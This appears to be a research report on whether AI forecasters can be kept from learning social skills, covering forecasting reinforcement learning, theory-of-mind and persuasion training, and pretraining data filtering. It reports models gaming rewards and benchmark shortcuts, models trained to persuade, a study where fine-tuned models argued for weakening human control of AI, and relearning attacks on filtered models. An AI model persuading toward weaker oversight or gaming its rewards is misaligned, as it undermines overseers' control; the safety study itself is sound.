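Bueno de Mesquita's record is impressive if the reports are right. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, told the Hoover Institution that the agency had tested the model on scores of issues before the events happened and found it 90 percent accurate. Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling* reports that Feder used the model well over a thousand times, and that it was always right when it disagreed with the experts. It also lists successes such as predicting Ayatollah Khomeini's successor in Iran five years ahead, when most experts considered that result very unlikely.

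Skeptics think the 90 percent accuracy figure is implausibly high. Much of the record is hard for outsiders to check because the CIA has kept even the dates of some forecasts secret. An accuracy figure also means little without a baseline. If 85 percent of proposed policies fail, someone who always predicts failure will be right 85 percent of the time. Feder's claim about disagreements with experts would answer this objection, but it rests on his own account, and he used the model for years. A list of famous successes is weaker evidence because it leaves out the failures.

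Published tests are better evidence. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) compared a later version of the model with several rivals on European Union decisions, and the later version did better in most of the tests. However, the tests were preliminary, and one important variable had the same value in all but nine cases. Green's game theorists did no better than students, but they worked from short descriptions, mostly for less than an hour, and without detailed estimates of what each party wanted, so their results are not a fair test of Bueno de Mesquita's method.

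Bueno de Mesquita does not always rely on experts. *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011), a reply to the forecasting writers Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, describes a prediction about revolution in Egypt that used no detailed knowledge of the country. The prediction came from a general theory of how leaders stay in power, which implied that the likely rewards of revolt were rising quickly in 2010 while the risks were not. The theory still represents what people want, but only crudely, as a preference for large rewards and low risks. A developer might decide that such a theory is safe to keep because it would be little help in deceiving any particular person.

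### The case for base rates

Forecasters can often use base rates, sometimes called the outside view, instead of working out what people are thinking. Green and Armstrong tested a version of this in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004). Experts listed past conflicts that resembled each of eight test cases and rated how similar they were. The researchers used the outcome of the conflict each expert rated most similar as the forecast. These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for unaided experts. When the expert had thought of at least two similar conflicts and had direct experience of the closest, the forecasts were right 60 percent of the time, about as often as forecasts made by acting out the roles.

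Only real cases seem to improve forecasts. In *Value of expertise*, Green and Armstrong asked some students to imagine 100 similar situations and estimate how often each outcome would occur. They were right 33 percent of the time, the same as students who just picked an outcome. An AI system has an advantage over the experts, who had to rely on memory, because it can search for thousands of real cases.

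The forecasting blog Telling the Future credits AI's accuracy mainly to base rates. In August 2026, it conceded that language models generally have worse judgment than people, because they have not learned from life experience how things tend to go. But it argued that human forecasters often use judgment only because proper analysis would take too long, while a model can do a week's research in half an hour.

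A forecaster without social modeling could use base rates even for many questions about named actors. To predict whether the US Congress will pass a bill, it could count how often bills with similar support have passed by the same point in a session. Those results already reflect the motives of voters and legislators. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* makes the related point that, in predicting whether the United States will bomb a country, the biggest improvement comes from knowing whether the country is Iran or Canada, and further skill adds comparatively little.

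The same post gives figures that set a rough limit on how much any skill can contribute. On mostly geopolitical questions, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a constant answer of 50 percent by 0.13 Brier points, which puts their average score at about 0.12. Some of that improvement comes from base rates and some from insight into the people involved, but nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes. A 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on sports results and 6 percent on box-office receipts. This result supports simple methods, although sports leagues try to keep games unpredictable, and neither subject involves much diplomacy.

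Using base rates still requires some social modeling, because someone has to choose which cases to count. The auditor deadline could be compared with earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies, with promises to the current administration, or with corporate deadlines in general. To choose among them, a forecaster needs some idea of why companies keep promises. It could average all three, which would usually be safe but would make the forecast less precise. For a decision with no close precedent, it would have few relevant cases to average.

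### Underestimating AI progress

Base rates have been a poor guide for questions about AI itself. Both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. It solved one in September, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.90.

Forecasts of AI progress have missed many times, and in the same direction. A single miss would prove little, because events that a good forecaster gives a 5 percent chance should still happen about one time in twenty. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, but by Todd's count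 the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he had still predicted a top score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September.

One explanation is that these mistakes came from a single large error. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a forecaster who is wrong about the overall pace will be wrong about dozens of questions at once. On this view, forecasters might do better in future. The other explanation is that their usual method, which is to start from historical frequencies and adjust slightly, does not suit AI. That method works when the future resembles the past, but in AI, trends such as scaling laws, which relate performance to computing power, may be a better starting point.

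Neither explanation has much to do with modeling what people think. Companies' choices played a part, since they had to decide to spend the computing power, and Todd found that company leaders, who know their own plans, erred slightly in the other direction. But most forecasters knew that the companies wanted to build better models. They misjudged how well the technology would work. Better social modeling would probably not have corrected this, so withholding it would probably do little harm to forecasts of AI capabilities.

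Telling a forecasting system to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't work well. According to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, the system just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow. A restricted forecaster would need better methods for forecasting technical trends, which its developer could work on without teaching it anything about people.

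### What a restricted forecaster could still answer

A forecaster without social modeling could therefore be quite useful for AI safety. It could estimate progress on benchmarks, the cost of running models and the spread of AI through the economy, though it would be subject to the same errors about the pace of progress as other forecasters. For example, it could help a safety team decide how soon it needs a defense against automated hacking. It could also reasonably estimate the outcomes of repeated decisions that leave good records, such as how long a ministry takes to finalize a draft rule.

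Other questions could be divided between the forecaster and people. Suppose OpenAI would pause training only after a serious incident. The forecaster uses technical data to estimate a 40 percent chance of such an incident in the next six months. A panel of people who know the company estimates a 50 percent chance that it would then pause, so the overall chance of a pause is 20 percent. If the panel's estimate is wrong by 30 percentage points, the final forecast is wrong by only 12, which worsens its expected Brier score by 0.12², or about 0.014. If the panel had judged the whole question and been wrong by 30 points, the expected score would have worsened by 0.09.

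This works less well when nearly all the uncertainty is about the decision. Safety planners may want to know whether a rival would match a developer's pause, whether a government means its threat to block a model, or whether a company will keep a promise once doing so becomes expensive. A restricted forecaster would have only base rates for these questions, so its answers would often be too vague to act on. There are few cases of one AI company pausing in response to another, so planners would have to ask human experts or use a forecaster that understands the companies' leaders.

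## What carries over between forecasting training and social training

A developer who trains a forecaster only on rainfall and commodity prices is betting that this training won't also make the model better at reading people, and that a model can become a good forecaster without practice at reading people. Both bets are about transfer, which is a change in one ability caused by training on another. Training experiments can test both bets directly. Researchers have trained models to forecast in many experiments, and in theory of mind or persuasion in a fair number, but they have mostly tested each kind of model only on the subject it was trained on.

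### How a model learns from resolved questions

Most of these forecasters are trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned the most reward. The procedure for training on past events has five steps.

1. A language model reads dated news articles and writes questions about the events in them, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by July 17, 2025. Some researchers take questions from prediction markets instead.
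2. The developer picks a date before the outcome was known and hides everything published later. Ideally, the event also happened after the model's original training ended, so that the model can't simply remember it.
3. The model reasons about the question several times, often four, and ends each attempt with a probability.
4. A program scores each attempt. A common reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, −(p − y)² for a forecast p and an outcome y, so a perfect forecast earns 0 and the worst possible one earns −1.
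5. Training makes the reasoning behind the better attempts more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely.

Suppose the event happened, and four attempts gave it 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. Their rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, which average −0.30. Relative to that average, the attempts score −0.34, −0.06, +0.14 and +0.26, so training strengthens the reasoning that led to 60 and 80 percent. Comparing attempts within a group this way is usually called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO.

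No person has to write or label the questions, so developers can produce them in bulk. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) started from about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, and another discarded the bad ones, leaving 52,183. The researchers trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, on these and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

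Most of Chandak and colleagues' questions ask for a name or a place, so the model gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right. A version of the Brier score for such questions gives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. When they used this reward alone, the model learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence near zero in about 40 percent of attempts, because a correct guess made with low confidence received so little reward. Adding one point for any correct answer reduced the share of "Unknown" to about 4 percent. The extra point preserves the incentive to report confidence honestly. If an answer has a chance c of being right, the expected reward is c + 2cq − q², which is highest when q equals c.

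### Leaks, luck and overconfidence

The training can easily go wrong, and some of the remedies affect what else the model might learn.

The simplest problem is leaked answers. Over 40 percent of the questions Chandak and colleagues first selected contained the answer in their text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer instead of reasoning about the future. Search engines can also leak answers, because publishers update old articles. The researchers therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and gave the model only articles from at least a month before each question resolved.

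Luck is harder to remove. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of forecasting whether a die will land on six. The right answer is one in six, but if the die does land on six, a forecast of 50 percent earns −0.25 and the right one earns −0.69, so training strengthens the worse forecast. Such errors cancel out over enough questions, but they slow learning. Levy measured the effect with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. If the correct answer was 40, the model had a 40 percent chance of being scored against 100 and was otherwise scored against 0. In one run, the model's results were closer to those of a model rewarded for correct answers, while in another, with different random draws, they were closer to those of a model rewarded only for using the right format.

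One remedy is to score forecasts against a better target than a single outcome. Levy used the prices of the 512 busiest markets on the betting site Polymarket. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, instead used how often teams had won past American football games from a similar position. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way became as well calibrated as the betting market. A developer who wants to avoid social modeling has reason to prefer historical win rates, because they are base rates, while a model trained to match market prices may learn to imitate the traders' social modeling. But win rates require many similar past cases, which are available for football but not for tariff negotiations.

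A more technical problem makes models overconfident. The usual version of GRPO divides each attempt's relative score by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, worked out how this distorts forecasts. Suppose an event has a 20 percent chance and the model's attempts cluster around 20 percent. If the event happens, a small change in the forecast moves its Brier score four times as much as if it doesn't. The rewards are therefore four times as spread out when the event happens, and dividing by the spread gives that outcome only a quarter of its proper weight. By their formula, the model's best forecast becomes about

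(0.20 / 4) / (0.20 / 4 + 0.80) ≈ 0.06.

So training pushes an honest 20 percent down toward 6 percent, and the distortion increases as the forecasts fall.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in a 14-billion-parameter model. With the usual version of GRPO, 39 percent of the model's forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, compared with 8 percent without the division. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an event with Emmanuel Macron, the overconfident model's reasoning put the chance at almost zero, but its final answer was exactly zero. Ye and colleagues found that the division hardly changed how often the outcome a model rated most likely was correct, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the overconfidence.

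Removing the division caused a different problem for Turtel and colleagues. Some of the model's reasoning turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. They added a scorer that penalized this and could also reward good explanations. This is a reasonable way to keep the reasoning readable, but it gives up some of the safety advantage of grading forecasters on results alone. A developer worried about persuasion could keep the penalty for gibberish and leave out the reward for good explanations.

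### Gains beyond the training questions

Forecasting training improves forecasts of new questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions, using a logarithmic score as the reward, and tested it on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. Its Brier score improved by 27 percent, from 0.247 to 0.179, and the trained model beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

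The original Brier score of 0.247 was barely better than always answering 50 percent. Much of the gain from training probably came from better calibration. Before training, the model's stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 22 percentage points, and afterwards by about 10. If the gap was roughly the same at every level of confidence, it added about 0.2175² ≈ 0.047 to the Brier score before training and 0.1042² ≈ 0.011 afterwards. The difference, about 0.036, is roughly half of the total improvement. A model can correct overconfidence without learning anything about people, so this half of the gain should carry little risk of improving social skills.

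Better calibration carries over to other subjects. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test academic knowledge and reasoning. None of these involves predicting the future, but the model's confidence matched its accuracy better on all three. The researchers suggest using the better calibration to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), for instance by having the model answer "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 10 percent. They measured calibration but not the number of hallucinations.

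It is less clear how far the forecasting gains themselves carry over. In Chandak and colleagues' experiments, training only on questions that ask for a name or place did not improve the model's answers to yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found wider transfer after training three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on live questions. Each evening the models searched the web and answered 500 yes-or-no questions about the next day, and the following evening the system looked up the outcomes and updated the models. After eight days, the models had improved in most subject areas, and also on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they had not practiced.

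This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a general forecaster from a narrow set of questions. But Han and colleagues let the models read prediction-market websites while searching, so the models may have partly learned to find a market price and copy it. That skill would help in many subjects and formats.

Ye and colleagues tested how much a forecaster gains from better research and how much from better use of the results. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates. On 230 events, training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so they are higher than scores for yes-or-no questions. The researchers then saved the articles that the original and trained models had found, and had each model forecast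 from both collections.

| | Articles found by the original model | Articles found by the trained model | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts by the original model | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Forecasts by the trained model | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, and better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06. With no articles, the trained model still scored about 0.035 better. Most of the gain therefore came from how the model turned evidence into probabilities. The model may have become more cautious, learned more about base rates or come to understand the people in the news better, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

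Some of the skill depends heavily on the set-up. Ye and colleagues trained the same GLM model with OpenForecaster's method, which supplies the articles during training. The model's Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on their own questions, though the margins of error overlap, and improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on another benchmark. The trained model made only 8 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12 for the untrained model, so it had less evidence to work with.

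The papers on OpenForecaster, *Future-as-Label*, FutureWorld and AlphaBet (Ye and colleagues' system) report no test of theory of mind or persuasion after training. This is a serious gap, because their training questions included some about people. Chandak and colleagues removed every question with a numerical answer from OpenForecaster's training set, and many of the remaining questions are about which person would win, resign or take office. If forecasting practice teaches social modeling, the effect should show up in OpenForecaster. Its weights are public, so other researchers could check this fairly easily.

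### Training on theory of mind

Researchers have tested transfer more carefully when training models in theory of mind. As in CogBattery, the test questions are mostly about stories whose characters may be wrong about where an object is. A first-order question is "Where does Ann think it is?", and a second-order question is "Where does Ann think Ben thinks it is?"

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on seven combinations of three such tests. The model became much better at the tests it was trained on. On FANToM, which is based on conversations that people join and leave, its score rose from 27 to 91.5 percent. But on OpenToM, which was not used in training, all seven versions scored between 56.9 and 61.8 percent, compared with 59.2 percent before training. The FANToM-trained model also did slightly worse overall than the untrained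 one on two tasks that used the same kind of conversation but asked for a list of the characters who knew a fact or could answer a question.

Another result suggested that the model was using a trick. After training on first-, second- and third-order questions from the Hi-ToM test, it answered 94 percent of fourth-order questions correctly but only 73 percent of first-order ones. Fourth-order questions ask what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks, so they should be much harder.

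*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, June 2026) identified the trick, which is that the answer on Hi-ToM is nearly always where the object was when the first person named in the chain left the scene. Answering by this rule gets 95 percent of all the questions right, and 99 percent of the third- and fourth-order ones, and requires no reasoning about what anybody else believes. The paper also found shortcuts of some kind in four of eight popular tests, including FANToM and ExploreToM, which Sarangi and Salam had also used for training.

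Zhong and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on OpenToM, where they had found no shortcut, and saw some transfer. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also saw some transfer in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, when they trained models with half a billion to 7 billion parameters on questions from Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. The table shows reinforcement learning results for 7-billion-parameter models, in percentage points.

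| Study | Practiced test | Gain on it | Unpracticed test | Gain on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarangi and Salam | FANToM | 64.5 | OpenToM | 0.7 |
| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM (has shortcuts) | 32.3 | Hi-ToM | −8.3 |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM (no shortcut found) | 42.7 | ToMATO | 2.9 |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM (no shortcut found) | 42.7 | ExploreToM | 9.0 |
| Lu and colleagues | Hi-ToM | 31.2 | ToMi | 19.3 |

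The largest transfer, to ToMi in the last row, is probably the least informative. Like Hi-ToM, ToMi uses stories about characters who move objects around, so a trick that works on one may also work on the other. It is also one of the four tests in which Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts. The 9-point gain on ExploreToM may come from shortcuts too. The most trustworthy figure is the 2.9-point gain on ToMATO, a test based on conversations, because the researchers found no shortcut in it or in the training data. By that measure, about 7 percent of the improvement carried over.

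Sarangi and Salam's result is compatible with a transfer of this size. They tested each model on 600 OpenToM questions, so a score near 60 percent could be off by about 4 points either way, and they could easily have missed a gain of 3 points. Together, the studies suggest that training a small model on one kind of theory-of-mind question makes it slightly better at other kinds, and that shortcuts in the training data can eliminate that benefit.

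If theory-of-mind training barely improves performance on other theory-of-mind tests, it seems unlikely to improve forecasting much. In the closest available check, Lu and colleagues tested their trained models on 1,319 school math problems and found that they did no better or worse than before. This result isn't conclusive, because forecasting has more to do with people than school math does, but it counts against the idea that any practice at reasoning makes a small model better at everything.

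In a test of social skills, a forecaster might do badly on Hi-ToM just because it hasn't learned the trick, or do well because it has. In either case, the score would be weak evidence of how well it understands people. Similarly, in the hide-and-seek experiments, a Qwen model learned to win more often without learning to predict its opponent.

### Training on persuasion

Persuasion training seems to carry over more easily. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, to persuade other language models. The approach draws on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal.

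Suppose a legislator thinks a bill has a 30 percent chance of working and will vote for it only if that rises to at least 50 percent. If the sponsor commissions a perfectly accurate study, it will support the bill, and win the legislator's vote, 30 percent of the time. The sponsor can do better with a lenient study that always supports a bill that works but also supports three-sevenths of those that don't. This study supports the bill with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the bills it supports work, so a favorable result raises the legislator's estimate to exactly 50 percent. The sponsor has doubled the chance of a yes vote without lying, even though the legislator knows how lenient the study is.

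Forecasting skill might help a persuader decide how much to reveal, because that decision requires predicting how the listener's probabilities will change, and good forecasters have practice with that sort of calculation. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

In Cheng and You's training, one model wrote messages in favor of a claim, and a second model, the listener, read them and chose one of seven positions, from strong opposition to strong support. The first model received a higher reward the closer the listener moved to the desired position. The first model, which had 3 billion parameters, became much more persuasive, comparable to large models, and it also did better against kinds of listener it had not trained with. All the listeners were language models. Forty-five people reviewed 149 of the conversations and generally found the simulated listener's changes of mind reasonable,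 but the model did not try to persuade them. The persuasion training that Hackenburg and colleagues tested on people also worked best with small open models, so the result is plausible.

Training can also change whether a model tries to persuade at all. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 short arguments on uncontroversial subjects, with deceptive arguments filtered out. They then had a simulated user express doubt about various claims and counted how often the model argued for the claim without being told to persuade anyone.

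| Kind of claim | Before training | After training on harmless persuasion | After training on "evil" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts, such as kidnapping | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The last column comes from a separate model trained to give stereotypically villainous answers. That model also argued for true claims only 6 percent of the time, down from 91 percent.

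Chang and colleagues also tried to produce the same behavior by steering the model instead of retraining it. They identified patterns in the model's internal activity associated with being evil, flattering users or making things up, and strengthened these patterns while the model answered. The model took on the expected personality but did not consistently try to persuade more often. Strengthening a pattern drawn from examples of persuasion had just as little effect on how often it tried. Stronger steering or a better choice of pattern might have worked, but this evidence suggests that persuading people is not a simple trait that a developer could increase or reduce with one internal adjustment.

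The experiment counted attempts to persuade, regardless of how good the arguments were. Akbulut and colleagues' study of manipulation found that how often a model used manipulative techniques was a poor predictor of how much it changed people's minds. The fine-tuned Qwen model may therefore have been more willing to persuade without being any better at it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) measures the effect on readers by asking for their political position before and after they read a model's message. It first fine-tunes a model on conspiracy material, then trains it further on persuasive texts, either by imitation or by teaching it to prefer some texts over others. Comparing the resulting messages with a neutral text and with GPT-4's messages shows how much each stage of training adds to the change in people's attitudes.

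Training a forecaster on written explanations might carry the same risk as training a model on Chang and colleagues' harmless arguments. For example, a company might fine-tune its forecaster on thousands of good rationales so that clients find its reports useful. Many rationales argue for one conclusion, and a model trained on enough of them might start arguing for conclusions in other contexts. Rationales that list the evidence on both sides would probably carry less risk.

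### Narrow practice and general reasoning

On the whole, these results suggest that forecasting and social skills can be trained separately. Forecasting training improved calibration and the use of evidence, neither of which requires a better model of other minds. Small models trained on theory of mind mostly learned the particular test and improved little on another test of the same ability. This limited transfer gives developers some reason to hope that forecasting training will leave social skills roughly unchanged.

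The main reason for doubt is that transfer may depend on how a model learns. Zhong and colleagues trained one copy of their model to answer OpenToM questions directly and another to reason in writing first. The first copy's score on ToMATO fell from 67.5 to 56.8 percent, while the second's rose to 70.4. Both had trained on the same kind of stories, so the second copy seems to have improved because it learned a better way of reasoning. Most forecasting training also rewards long written reasoning. A model that learns to keep track of which official knew what, and when, could do the same with people in a conversation.

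A developer might reduce this risk by training the forecaster to give a probability without reasoning first. Singh and colleagues got good results this way, but their football questions had many comparable past cases. On one-off political events, a model would probably be much less accurate if it couldn't reason in writing. Training on questions about topics like rainfall may also reduce the risk, since reasoning about them gives a model little practice at tracking what officials know.

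Model size is another reason for caution, because nearly all the social training experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the effects of training can change with size. After Lu and colleagues' training, models with 3 billion parameters or fewer gave much shorter answers with little reasoning in them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 88 percent shorter while its score on Hi-ToM nearly doubled. Their best 7-billion-parameter model instead learned to keep track of what each character had seen, and GPT-4o-mini answered more questions correctly when given this model's reasoning. If larger models are more likely to learn the underlying skill instead of a trick, they may also transfer more of it. Frontier models are far larger than the models in these experiments, and their developers use much more reinforcement learning.

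Forecasting practice would also not remove any social skill a model already had, which can be considerable. Zhong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model answered two-thirds of the questions on ToMATO correctly before any extra training.

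## Filtering social content out of the training data

Language models get much of their social skill from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. A developer could try to withhold this skill by removing social text from the data before pretraining. No published study appears to have done this for persuasion, deception or theory of mind. However, researchers have filtered out medicine and hazardous biology with good results, and others have tested what happens when the filter targets a skill rather than a subject.

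### Removing medicine and keeping biology

The most precise method so far filters single tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to make models bad at it while keeping them good at related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

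A filter needs examples of what to remove, and people are slow at labeling medical text token by token. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. Claude models described the features and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. A token next to a medical one also counted if it activated at least one of them at any strength, and the researchers repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. The labels could therefore cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

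Running this procedure on all the training text would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used the labels to train a classifier that needs less. Whether "virus" is a medical word depends on the words before and after it, so the classifier combines two small language models, one processing the text forwards and one backwards, to estimate the probability that each token is medical. It disagreed with the labels on about 11 percent of tokens.

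Rathi and Radford then used the classifier in two ways. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also skips that training, and it replaces each medical token with a blank marker so that the model doesn't receive the token as input either. Removal leaves gaps in sentences, but the model learns less medicine than it does with loss masking.

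Removing individual tokens left the largest model predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents left it level with an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure is probably rough because it relies on extending the trend below the smallest model. Computing power in this kind of training grows with about the square of model size, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much as the smallest.

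On questions from Indian and American medical exams, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored about as well as guessing. Asked an open question about health, one filtered model said bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss on the retained subjects, except a slight dip in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

### Filtering whole documents

Document filtering is cruder, but researchers have tried it on larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents on biology related to biological weapons. Their filter flags any document containing at least two terms from a list of technical words, and a classifier then selects which of these to drop. A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every flagged document, more than 8 percent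 of the total. Even the two-stage version used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the missing knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood.

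O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms, and suggest that getting good data may be harder for an attacker. The biology dataset they used, along with related tests, cost its makers over $200,000 to build. Getting data would be a much smaller obstacle for persuasion, because anyone can collect millions of advertisements, speeches and opinion columns for free.

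*Deep Ignorance* also found that filtered models could still use the removed facts when the prompt supplied them. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt.

Filters vary a good deal in how well they work. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Accuracy on a test of such knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Yet when the team added a second check, using the classifier that had best recognized harmful text in its tests, the resulting filter slightly raised the weapons score. Developers of a social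 filter would therefore have to train models on the filtered text to find out whether it works.

Besides filtering out unwanted text, a developer can train the model against predicting it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that push the model away from predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

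### From a subject to a skill

Social content is harder to filter out than medical content, because medicine has its own vocabulary and journals, while people reason about and try to persuade each other in nearly every kind of writing. Models also seem to learn facts and procedures from different kinds of documents. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced models' answers back to the documents that influenced them. For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents each time, and the answer often appeared in them. For simple math problems, the same documents influenced many answers, usually by showing how to solve that type of problem. Social skill is probably more like solving math problems, so a developer could not remove it by finding the few documents that contain the answers.

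O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors. But persuading people well is an ability rather than a tendency, so this evidence applies to it only indirectly.

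*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) tests this more directly in chess, using models trained to predict the next move in recorded games. Some models saw only games in which nobody ever gave check, meaning a direct attack on the king. Given the first check in a new game, these models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models trained on all games. The models trained without checks had still learned most of what makes a good reply to one.

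Ranking the legal replies is only part of responding to check, though, and withholding examples did leave another model much worse at the skill overall. Its training games included checks, but the replies were loss-masked, so it was never trained to predict them. It put about half of its probability on illegal moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 percent for a fully trained model.

Late in training, the masked models could regain the skill with less than 1 percent of the data that a new model would need to reach the same level, not counting a short warm-up. As a control, Marosi and Antal taught the models an equally difficult but arbitrary rule, which took 2.4 to 16 times as much data. The models had therefore already learned something specific to escaping from check. Models that had learned more in general needed less data to regain the skill.

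The same happened with a programming language in a 7-billion-parameter model. After filtering removed 97 percent of the Rust documents, 18 percent of the model's Rust programs compiled, compared with 45 percent for an unfiltered model. The filtered model then closed half the gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1 percent of the data that the unfiltered model had needed to get that far. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where the models resisted relearning from an attack that used 300 million tokens, since that was only 0.055 percent of the pretraining data. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability. On this evidence, a filtered forecaster might start out bad at persuasion but learn it quickly from a modest amount of data.

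A stronger filter would also have to remove text that teaches a skill indirectly. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that language models can learn grammatical rules even after researchers remove the sentences that directly illustrate them. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimated which of the remaining sentences teach a given rule. When they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences, about 2.5 percent of the text, and retrained, accuracy on that rule fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed similar sentences at random, while accuracy on other rules hardly changed.

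A developer could try the same method on theory of mind. They might find passages like this: "Ann left the letter in the drawer. While she was out, Ben burned it. She came home and opened the drawer." The passage doesn't mention a belief, but a model that keeps track of what Ann knows can predict the last sentence more easily. The method would be much harder to apply to theory of mind than to grammar, because there are far more ways to show a false belief than to break a grammatical rule.

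### Attempts to filter out deception

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has the closest experiment to a test of a deception filter. It studies whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes models behave badly. Filtering out discussion of AI brought only marginal improvement over adding examples of good behavior. The experiment measured how models tend to behave, so it gives little evidence on whether filtering would make a model less able to deceive. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic suggest leaving out research papers that describe how an AI could scheme or deceive, but they haven't tested this.

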